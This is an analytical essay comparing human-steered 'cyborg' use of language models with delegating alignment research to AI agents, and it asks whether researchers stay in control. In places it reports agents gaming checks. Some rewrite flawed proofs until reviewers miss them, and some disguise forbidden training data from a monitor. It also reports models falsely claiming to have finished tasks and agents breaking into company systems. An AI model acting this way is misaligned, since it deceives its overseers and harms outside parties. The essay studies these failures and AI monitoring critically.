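ukc10014's *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)* (2023) is an account of using these methods to write an argument. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano had published an essay in 2018 about whether an AI that doesn't share human goals might still be a good successor to humanity. One of his suggestions was to simulate the evolution of a civilisation, see how decent it turned out to be, and then perhaps hand the world over to it. ukc10014 set out to write a reply with the help of a base model, code-davinci-002, and two tuned ones, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. They describe the study as neither rigorous nor quantified.

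The base model was good for exploring the subject. ukc10014 used Bonsai, a tool similar to Loom, to have it imitate Christiano and then, when the imitation became repetitive, to simulate a panel discussing "the point of view of the universe", with thinkers ranging from the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick to the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant. The model invented some of its sources, including an author called "Genersurzenko, V." and, apparently, a work by the real AI researcher Frank Rosenblatt. The ideas attributed to them still seemed reasonable. A researcher can use such an idea, but she has to defend it herself because there is nobody to cite.

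ukc10014 also found that long branches didn't suit this kind of work. After enough text, the original question dropped out of the model's limited memory, and the model began to repeat itself or rant. janus could let a story drift for 300 pages, but an argument has to stay on its question, so ukc10014 mostly generated many short branches instead.

The tuned models kept to the subject better than the base model. ChatGPT-4 explained points that Christiano had left unclear, gave examples of unfamiliar ideas from decision theory, and made a fair attempt to identify what he and a commenter disagreed about. It could also break the essay into ten or a hundred questions, which would help a newcomer, though none was surprising after what the base model had produced. It was much less useful as a critic. It tended to support whatever ukc10014 suggested, and it offered little of interest when given a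 whole draft to improve, though it did better when asked about one section at a time.

Checking everything the models wrote was slow. ukc10014 read pages of text to see whether the model had made something up and whether the rest improved the essay, then reread the whole draft for contradictions. Summaries were a particular problem because the model sometimes invented a fact to fit what had come earlier in the conversation. ChatGPT-4's summary of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a long work of moral philosophy, looked passable, but ukc10014 didn't know the book well enough to judge it. They concluded that the human still did most of the reasoning and planning, and that it wasn't clear whether the models had reduced the work or added to the confusion.

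These models are more than three years old, and a current one would keep track of an essay far better. It would probably make fewer mistakes in the summary too, but a reader who doesn't know the book still couldn't tell which parts were wrong.

### A mathematics workbench in 2026

Agents can now attempt much of the planning that ukc10014 had to do alone. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google DeepMind for professional mathematicians. The user brings a problem, and a coordinating agent asks exactly what they want to prove. It then drafts a research question and a set of goals, and starts work once the user has approved them. Several agents work in parallel, each on its own line of work, and they can search the literature, write and run code, or call on a stronger reasoning model for a proof. The user can step in at any time, and the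 system asks for help when it gets stuck.

The mathematician therefore sets the goal and can change it, while the agents decide most of the steps towards it, sometimes for hours at a stretch. AI reviewers check each report, and all of them have to approve it before the system marks it as finished. The mathematician then checks the result.

Marc Lackenby used the system to settle Problem 21.10 in the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open problems in group theory. Mathematicians can describe a group by a list of generators and a list of relations, which are equations that the generators satisfy. The problem was whether every finite group has a finite description of this kind in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite, and the answer is yes.

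Lackenby typed in the problem, and the system started one attempt to prove the claim and another to disprove it. One agent searched by computer for descriptions without the required property. It found two but concluded that they didn't settle the question, because the same group can have many descriptions. While AI reviewers were discussing its report, one identified a method that might prove the claim, and the agent tried to prove it instead. A reviewer found a gap in the resulting proof. When Lackenby read the failed proof, he found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy" in it and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the complete proof. He then generalised the result, added examples, and had the system review his version, which found two small errors.

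By the strict definition in the 2023 post, this was not a cyborg, because an AI reviewer proposed the decisive change of direction and another agent accepted it before Lackenby saw the draft. He intervened only a handful of times, whereas someone working through a 300-page branch in Loom might do so 1,500 times. But one of Lackenby's interventions supplied a step the agents had not found. He thought the system worked best for someone who already knew the area, which fits ukc10014's trouble with Parfit.

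Two other mathematicians had similar success. Gergely Bérczi got proofs of two conjectures, though detailed checks were still under way when the paper appeared. A margin note in one report pointed him to the key insight. Semon Rezchikov got a lemma that essentially answered a technical question from his research, and said the system had also helped him abandon a bad idea sooner. The developers selected these successes, and they acknowledge that other users found the system less helpful.

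Zheng and colleagues report that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent) in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard research-style problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, scored 19 per cent. The system's score was a record in May 2026, though later systems have passed it. The system worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, with no limit on model calls and no human help after the question. The result shows that organising a model into a team of agents helps, though it uses more computing, but it doesn't measure what a mathematician adds to the team.

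The checking can also go wrong and make the human's job harder. An agent that can't fix a flawed proof sometimes rewrites it until the AI reviewers no longer notice the flaw, and a human may then struggle to find it too. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. Early users learned to recognise this and to trust such work less. Neat typesetting can also mislead mathematicians, who tend to take it as a sign of careful work, because a language model can typeset nonsense perfectly.

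### Wentworth's objection to weak tools

Soon after *Cyborgism* appeared in 2023, John Wentworth argued that most people planning to build AI tools for alignment research would build the wrong ones. He accepted that weak tools could help, as Google search does. But he thought most of the builders had almost no experience of the hard problems in alignment, so they would not know what was holding researchers up. He also thought many had turned to tools to avoid those problems. He compared them to founders who want to make products for biology labs but have never worked in one, and guessed that this inexperience cuts the chance of making something really useful by about a factor of ten.

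His first example of wasted effort was a tool for producing random ideas, because he thought researchers already had plenty of ideas. Coding tools interested him more, but coding an experiment took him hours or days, while working out which experiment to run took weeks or months. If it takes 30 working days to choose an experiment and two to code it, a tool that writes the code instantly shortens the job by only about 6 per cent. Because the most important thinking would still have to go through a person, he expected good tools to double the pace of work on the hard problems or, optimistically, to multiply it by five or ten. He advised builders to do some alignment research first and then make a tool for a few particular researchers. He would start by trying to show on screen what experts keep track of in their heads, such as the example they picture while working through mathematics.

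One reader defended idea generators like Loom, arguing that people tend to keep thinking in the direction they started. Loosely related text can change that direction, even if the person does all the useful thinking. The same reader worried that someone who took the text too seriously might start to prefer ideas that sound right to ideas they have worked through. Another reader thought Wentworth exaggerated the need for expertise, since many tools that help researchers, such as Google Scholar, are general-purpose. But this reader couldn't think of any single tool that had tripled a researcher's output.

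A third objected that random ideas are hopeless for complicated problems. If a solution must meet $n$ independent conditions and a random idea has an even chance of meeting each, the idea will meet all of them with probability $2^{-n}$. For 100 conditions, nobody could generate enough ideas. Loom avoids this problem only if the user can judge the conditions one at a time. She would then need about two tries per condition, or 200 in all.

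The early experience of cyborgism mostly supports Wentworth. janus and ukc10014 both got plenty of ideas from their models, but much less help making those ideas precise or turning them into an argument. Lackenby's case partly answers him, because a machine's idea was exactly what the problem needed. But Google built the system much as Wentworth recommended, with Lackenby advising on the workflow and the interface, which also makes him an unusually well-prepared user. He was also working on a problem where he could tell a gap in a proof from a dead end, whereas in much of alignment research there is no proof to check.

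## The case for delegating the work to AI agents

Someone working through a tree of continuations has to read, choose and edit before the model can go on, so the pair can't move faster than she does. With an agent, she only has to set the task and judge the result. Advocates of delegation conclude that an agent will outpace a cyborg, and by a wider margin as models get faster. They also think that if companies delegate the work of building more powerful AI while safety researchers do theirs by hand, the researchers will still be studying one generation of models when the next one comes out.

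### The bottleneck, with overhead

The simple form of Amdahl's law assumes that the model does its share of a job instantly and costs the person no time. In practice the model takes some time, and the person has to prompt it, read what it writes, check it and correct it. Suppose a job used to take her one unit of time. The AI takes over a share $p$ and works $s$ times as fast as she did, so that share now takes $p/s$. She still spends $1-p$ on the rest, plus an overhead $c$, measured as a fraction of the original time. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

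$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s} + c}$$

If the AI does half the work ten times as fast, then $p = 0.5$ and $s = 10$. With no overhead, $S$ is 1.82. An overhead of $c = 0.2$ lowers it to 1.33. At $c = 0.5$, $S$ is 0.95, so the pair is an inefficient cyborg and takes about 5 per cent longer than the human would without the AI. The pair breaks even when $c = p(1 - 1/s)$, which is 0.45 here.

Making the model faster has little effect on $S$. With an overhead of 0.2, a model a hundred times faster raises $S$ only from 1.33 to 1.43, while halving the overhead raises it to 1.54. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* illustrates the same point with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Buying ready-cut vegetables reduces the preparation to one minute but shortens the total time by only 23 per cent.

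Now suppose an agent takes 95 per cent of the job at the same tenfold speed, and the person spends 0.1 units on instructions and checking. $S$ rises to about 4.1. While the agent runs, she can also give tasks to other agents. Her only limit is then the 0.15 units of her own time that each job takes, so she can finish between six and seven jobs in the time one used to take. A Loom user can't do this, because the model stops every paragraph or so for her input.

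But delegation has an overhead too. If checking the agent's work properly takes 0.6 of the original time, $S$ falls to 1.34, no better than the cyborg with an overhead of 0.2. The case for delegation depends on how quickly a person can check work she didn't do.

In the same hypothetical race, safety research needs 12 more years and capabilities research needs 10. If capabilities researchers delegate and work four times as fast, dangerous agents arrive in two and a half years. Safety researchers working as cyborgs, with a speed-up of 1.33, would need nine years. They would have to work almost five times as fast as today to finish first.

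Cyborgists conceded part of this argument early. In *The Compleat Cybornaut*, ukc10014 wrote that cyborgism might carry a high "alignment tax", meaning what is given up by choosing a safer system over a less safe one, because a person with a non-agentic model might be considerably less productive than an agent. Better tools can lower $c$, but a cyborg by definition does the steering herself, so some of $1-p$ is always left for her to do.

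### Why tools tend to become agents

The argument that people will choose agents anyway is older than cyborgism. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called this kind of AI a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which would work out the best action and carry it out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argued that tools would lose to agents.

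One argument for delegating the work to AI agents is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system's decisions, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. A rival without an overseer has no such limit. Customers also mostly want outcomes rather than advice. A driver, for example, wants to be at her destination and would be happy not to drive at all. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure to delegate to continue. A firm that removes the overseer also takes a risk, because when a fast system goes wrong, people may not work out what is happening until the losses have mounted. Gwern cites the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital as an example.

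The other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to spend on a question and which experiment to run next. For example, statisticians who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

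This proof compares only performance. An agent with more ways to do well also has more ways to do harm, and Gwern doesn't claim otherwise. Gwern concludes that a world of tools would be unstable, because anyone who switched to agents would gain an advantage. Commercial development since 2024 has largely gone as Gwern expected.

Gwern notes that people check a tool less as they come to trust it. The same applies to cyborgs, so having a person approve every step doesn't guarantee safety. Gwern was also surprised by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents when it had only learned to predict text. A cyborg who asks a base model to continue a story about a schemer may get a workable scheme, and might act on it.

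### Agents as alignment researchers

By 2026, researchers could test delegation on alignment work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy), and complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). The study came from Anthropic and its fellows programme, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

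For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. Once the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the result. All five agents could read each other's findings.

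The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't succeed by neglecting one of them. A method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

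The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains were partial. In sycophancy runs that tested which parts of the set-up mattered, the full version closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

For comparison, 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about \$4 an hour in model use, compared with \$150 for a researcher.

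The comparison favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. The agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it did. Taking the best of 150 attempts also favours the agents through luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores contained random noise, the top score would still be more than two and a half standard deviations above the true value. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, but a researcher might have fixed this after one test run.

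Chen and colleagues also made a comparison more directly relevant to cyborgism. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. This is evidence against the view that agents mainly lack a good human idea to start from. We can infer little from it about steering in janus's sense, because nobody in the study worked alongside an agent and redirected it as results came in. The researcher contributed only at the start, and the agent was free to drop the idea after giving it a fair try.

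The agents showed the narrowness that cyborgists complain of in tuned models. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic technique from the existing literature. But human ideas were no more original. An AI judge rated the winning sycophancy method 39 out of 100 for novelty and the human ideas 36. When Chen and colleagues made the agents submit only methods the judge found novel, the winner's rating rose to 64, but in later audits it did worse than the method that had won without this requirement. On power seeking, another of the ten faults, the more novel method did much better.

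In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised that version's score in an automated audit to 65 per cent. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. In this test, though, the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

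Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an earlier project on a more open question, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap could be closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about \$18,000 of computing. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had ten times as many hours. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

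### What the companies report about their own work

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Over the previous six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and it calls its measurements preliminary.

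OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI justifies this with the same argument it made in 2022, that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. But it now adds that it can't assume safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

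Anthropic published its own index the same month, compiled from internal records such as Slack messages. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so people were still closely directing nearly two thirds of it.

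This close direction leaves people with much of the steering, though it isn't cyborgism, since the models are tuned agents. Anthropic has also tested how well people steer, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only what came before each wrong turn and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the first Claude's choice or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time.

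Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Handing over a decision could therefore help or hurt, and the researcher doesn't know which at the time. Still, the first test suggests that keeping all the steering human, as the 2023 post requires, now lowers the quality of the work as well as slowing it.

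The overall gains are smaller than the figures for single tasks. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. A speed-up below 2 means that $(1-p) + p/s + c$ in the formula is still more than half of the original time, even though Claude writes most of the code.

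At Anthropic, some of that time goes to code review. People there now produce code faster than others can review it, which the company attributes to Amdahl's law. *The Final Bottleneck*, a software developer's essay from February 2026, describes two ways to deal with this problem. A project can limit what comes in, as one called Pi does by automatically closing code contributions from people it doesn't already trust. Or it can use AI to review the code as well as write it. Anthropic does this with an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. When the company looked back at past failures of its website, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

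### Can anyone check the results?

Automated review lowers the overhead, but only by delegating some of the checking too. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents produced 1,601 methods, far too many for people to check by rerunning them, so Claude Opus 4.8 monitored code that the same model had written. A later review found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4 per cent. Most of those agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a luckier score. A few had tried to disguise forbidden training data from the monitor, and one planned to defend its data as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring itself.

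Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that delegation could fail badly even if no agent cheats or wants to do harm. They worry about the last step of the plan, when people and agents combine all the research into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. In most sciences a wrong result does limited damage before later work corrects it, but if this estimate is too optimistic, a company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

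Much of this work has no clear test of success, and human judgement about it is often wrong in consistent ways. One example is deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a stronger one. Another is combining studies that share the same weaknesses. Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or safe, and ten studies each give a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds that it is safe rise to $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1. If all ten depend on the same evidence, they count as only one study, and the chance that the model is scheming is still one in three. Treating them as independent would then make the estimated chance of scheming far too low, even if every study were correct.

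Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that judges miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which might reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. And copies of the same model share blind spots, so one copy is a weaker check on another. In developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of its attempts.

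Chen and colleagues accept this argument. They chose faults that have public benchmarks so that they could judge fixes by a score rather than by opinion, and they say that their results may not carry over to research that is harder to judge. So there is now good evidence for delegating work when people can write the test in advance, but no comparable evidence for the research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

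In reply, cyborgists can point to *Cyborgism*, where Kees and janus describe the opposite of a cyborg as someone who hands all of her agency to a black box and lets it optimise the world. The box's own preferences and biases shape whatever it returns. When an agent delivers a finished report, its user can check the calculations and rerun the code, but she can't easily tell which hypotheses it never tried or why it stopped where it did. A cyborg is present when those choices are made. Some of her overhead in the formula is therefore checking that a delegator has to do later or leave undone, so a speed comparison that ignores this work overstates the agent's advantage.

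The reply is good, but it doesn't show that the cyborg gets the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks that people judge badly, and their example of failure involves only humans. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, without evidence that it existed. A cyborg steering by her own judgement can make the same kind of error at every step. Her advantage over AI agents is that her errors are more likely to be familiar, and she makes fewer per month because she produces less.

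### When agents exceed their instructions

Delegation also means giving an agent access to computers, networks and other people's code. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system. For two weeks, while it tightened its controls, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In September it began publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, starting with six, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

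These incidents support the cyborgists' claim that users can't be sure what an agent will do while working toward a result, though they aren't evidence about whether agents' research findings are correct. A base model in Loom only adds text to a page, so it could not have broken into another company's systems unless a person carried out what it wrote.

Defenders of delegation can answer that a company is able to watch its agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and Mint reports that an automated monitor screened every action before it ran. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for closer automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. People therefore do very little of the checking, and whether it is enough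 depends almost entirely on how well the monitors choose those 50 records.

The pause at OpenAI also gave some support to Gwern's view that the pressure to use agents doesn't go away. In August the company placed extra security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, because of what it might be able to do in cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that over the following week, researchers used 59 per cent less computing power for training experiments on models of Astra's class. They moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

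## The case that the human may not stay in control, or stay the same

Cyborgists and advocates of delegation disagree about how much of the work a person should do, but both assume that the person still gives the directions. AI researcher David Krueger questioned this assumption in the comments on *Cyborgism*, objecting that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. If he is right, a researcher using Loom could feel entirely in control when she is not.

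### Krueger's objection and the replies

Krueger thought that someone who becomes a cyborg without understanding what they are doing might stay in control, be controlled by the machine part, or end up somewhere in between. He expected the system to be safe enough only if the person stayed in control.

One reader saw this mostly as a personal matter. They might not want to become a cyborg if it meant ceasing to be themselves, but the resulting cyborg could still have good aims. Because its AI is passive, the reader thought the cyborg posed no more alignment risk than any other technology. Changing and losing control can happen separately. Most people change a great deal between the ages of 20 and 40 but stay in control, and someone can lose control of a project without changing at all.

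Another reply rejected the idea of a halfway point. Its writer expected failure to look less like a power struggle and more like the person and the model developing goals that neither had before. For example, suppose a researcher likes to be surprised, and a base model's text tends to get stranger the longer it runs. Each time she keeps the most surprising continuation, the model has stranger text to continue. After fifty choices the pair is producing conspiracy fiction, although neither started with that goal.

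The same writer still thought that a cyborg would be easier to align than an AI system in many ways, because the problem develops gradually and people have long lived with technologies that influence how they think. The writer also argued that the human bottleneck that limits a cyborg's usefulness limits the damage it can do. Another reader wrote that people with great power tend to go "kind of crazy", so someone would have to align the human as well as the AI, which is harder than aligning the AI alone.

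Dupuis replied to Krueger that the whole point was to keep the human fully in control, and asked whether he worried more about cyborgs than about other systems with a human in the loop. Krueger said a clean, well-understood interface between human and AI would help, but called this a big ask under the current norms of AI development. Kees and janus concede in the post that there is a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency, so they accept the objection as an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, the main safeguard is the cyborg's own judgement, and Krueger questions whether the human would still be the one exercising it.

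janus also answered readers who worried about what long sessions do to the user. Seeing several continuations at once made janus less emotionally affected by the text than if a person had said the same thing, but text that felt true still affected them. They thought that only psychologically resilient people should become cyborgs. They also advised users to keep a purpose outside the simulator, which can be addictive for someone trying to escape the real world. This is sensible advice about who should start, but it gives nobody a way to check on them a year later.

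### Does the model steer too?

In a long comment on *Cyborgism*, a supporter wrote that the claim that the human does the steering is false if "stated unconditionally". The commenter argued that steering also happens within the model's contributions, and pointed out that the characters a model simulates sometimes seem to pursue goals.

A model can influence the route simply through the options it produces. Suppose a text could turn towards explanation A or explanation B, and the researcher would choose B whenever she saw it. If the model writes B with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of five continuations contains it is

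$$1 - (1-q)^5.$$

With $q = 0.5$, she will see B about 97 per cent of the time, but with $q = 0.02$, she will see it less than 10 per cent of the time. Her preference is the same in both cases, but with the second model she can rarely act on it unless she thinks of B herself and types it in.

Kees and janus answer that a base model predicts a text as if someone had already written it, and never gives a less accurate prediction to bring about an outcome. They compare prompting to rolling a ball over an uneven surface. A low probability of B is just part of the surface, which affects where the ball ends up but has no preference for any particular place.

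This works if the model's effects on the researcher's decisions are random and roughly cancel out over many choices. But a consistent bias will steer the researcher as reliably as deliberate guidance would. Tuned models have such biases, as Demski found when Claude kept recommending its maker's own training method, and base models get some from their training text. The researcher is steered either way, so it makes little difference whether the bias counts as a preference. Kees and janus also say in a footnote that the human and the AI together function as an agent, which makes it harder to insist that all the goals belong to one of them.

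### Changes in skill, belief and aims

Even if the researcher fully controlled every choice, the model could still change the person who makes the choices. The condition in the 2023 post, that only the person's preferences coordinate the work, describes a single moment. Suppose that in each session her interests move 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards the model's leanings. After 200 sessions, or about a year of working days, the weight of her original interests in her current ones is

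$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

The other 87 per cent comes from the model. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a gap in the definition. She was the only one steering on each of those days, and no single day's change was large enough for her to notice.

People often give up skills without losing control of anything. A researcher who lets a program format her references, for example, will get worse at formatting them. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that writing and arithmetic also reorganised what people do in their heads. They think the danger begins when an AI takes over the evaluating as well as the labour, and people don't develop new habits to replace what they gave up. Losing a skill therefore means losing control when the researcher needs that skill to judge the model. If she can no longer spot a gap in a proof, she can still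 pick one of the model's continuations, but she has no good basis for choosing. She may also not have time to relearn what she has forgotten.

Research is supposed to change what a researcher believes. Suppose the model suggests that a test has a flaw, and she reruns the test and finds it. She has learned something, because she would have concluded the opposite if the test had been sound. But if she believes in the flaw because fifteen fluent continuations assumed it, her belief doesn't depend on the test at all. Gutoreva and colleagues discuss "source monitoring", which is how people keep track of where they got an idea. When it fails, a researcher may remember the model's guess as something she read in a paper, and treat it as evidence. They also warn that users who always have an explanation at hand may still feel that they understand while losing the ability to check whether they do.

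Changes in aims are harder to judge, because often no experiment could show that an aim is mistaken. A medical student who wants to be a surgeon may find on the wards that she would rather care for the dying, and nobody would say that the hospital had taken control of her. Suppose a safety researcher sets out to study deception in AI and a year later is studying sycophancy. She may have learned something that convinced her sycophancy is more dangerous. But the model may instead have written well about sycophancy and badly about deception, so that her work on sycophancy went better. In that case the model's strengths changed her agenda without giving her a reason to change it. She would probably give the same explanation in both cases, because a year's work on any subject turns up good reasons to study it.

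### Otto's notebook

The idea that a tool can be part of someone's mind comes from philosophy. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. To get to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so the address is one of his beliefs even before he looks it up. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily and automatically trusting what he finds in it. He also wrote the entries because he believed them, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary for the entries to count as beliefs.

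Loom fits this description badly. Its user throws away most of what the model writes and should check the rest, so the model isn't part of her mind the way Otto's notebook is part of his. The model comes closer to being part of her mind as she becomes more fluent and starts to accept text without checking it. This is a problem for cyborgism because Kees and janus want a person to steer a model "as if it were a part of their own cognition", but the trust this requires would also stop her from checking what the model writes.

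A tool can be part of someone's mind without being under their control. If a neighbour secretly changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook, Otto still consults and trusts it, so it still works as his memory, but he goes to the wrong street. A company that updates a model could do something similar to everyone who relies on it, even with good intentions. Otto at least wrote the original entries, whereas most of what a language model contains comes from strangers.

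### Tests for a loss of control

Being able to go back to working without a model is an unreliable test of whether a researcher is still in control. Some changes can't be undone but involve no loss of control. Adults who can read, for example, can't see a word in their own language as only shapes, but learning to read didn't make them lose control. A researcher might also lose control while keeping all her skills and the ability to stop using the model, if working with it has changed what she wants so that she never stops.

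She could instead imagine what her earlier self would think. If the researcher of two years ago would approve of the change on full information, it looks like growth. But it is hard to decide what full information includes. To explain the change to her earlier self, she would have to repeat the arguments that produced it, and if they misled her the first time, they could do so again. If she left them out, her earlier self might reject a good change, just as a child might reject the interests she will have as an adult. The result can also depend on how far back the researcher goes. If her interests drift by 1 per cent a session, she might approve of each session's change but be horrified by the total.

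Software could easily record how often a writer rejects the model's suggestions, but that rate wouldn't show how much control she has. Suppose she asks for five continuations at a time, keeps one and never types a word. She rejects 80 per cent of what the model produces, yet the model writes every sentence of the book and supplies every turn in the plot. Her rejection rate would be the same whether she was steering the model with great skill, as janus claims to have done, or was bored and clicking on the longest paragraph each time.

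Gutoreva and colleagues suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled. One is how far her conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. The other is the mutual information between their decisions, which is the amount that knowing the AI's suggestion $X$ reduces the uncertainty about her decision $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose the AI suggests yes or no equally often, and a contrary user always does the opposite. Its suggestions determine all her decisions, even though she seems independent because she never agrees with it. The mutual information between its suggestions and her decisions is one bit, the maximum for a choice between yes and no. Two accountants who separately check the same sums and make no mistakes can also have mutual information of one bit between their answers, though neither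 influences the other.

An experimenter could plant errors among an AI's suggestions to test whether a researcher agrees with it because it influences her or because both are competent. If she accepts the errors as often as the correct suggestions, she is no longer judging them. This is probably the most useful test available, but it only works where somebody already knows the right answer, which rules out questions such as what her life's work should be.

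An outsider might also read the record of a session to work out whose reasons led to each decision. This is fairly easy in Lackenby's case, because an AI reviewer suggested trying to prove the claim and Lackenby supplied the missing step. It is much harder if a researcher uses a model she has trained on her own notes. The outsider may credit the model with a reason that she had written down herself and forgotten. After years of working with the model, she may also repeat arguments it often generates when she speaks in a meeting, and the outsider will take them for her own.

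These tests fail in different cases, so a researcher who used several would catch more than with any one. Before a project, she could write down what she wants to find out and why. She could work without the model for a week every few months, let someone plant errors for her to catch, and ask a colleague who doesn't use the same model to compare her notes from before and after. These checks would work best for detecting changes in her skills, and reasonably well for changes in her beliefs. They would also show if her aims had changed, but she and her colleague would still have to argue about whether the change was for a good reason.

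### Personal models, shared models and brain signals

A model trained on one researcher's notes can reinforce her old mistakes, even though it seems like the safest kind of partner because any preferences in it should be hers. Those preferences date from when she wrote the notes. If she was wrong about something for three years, the model will keep suggesting it in her own style, which may make it especially convincing.

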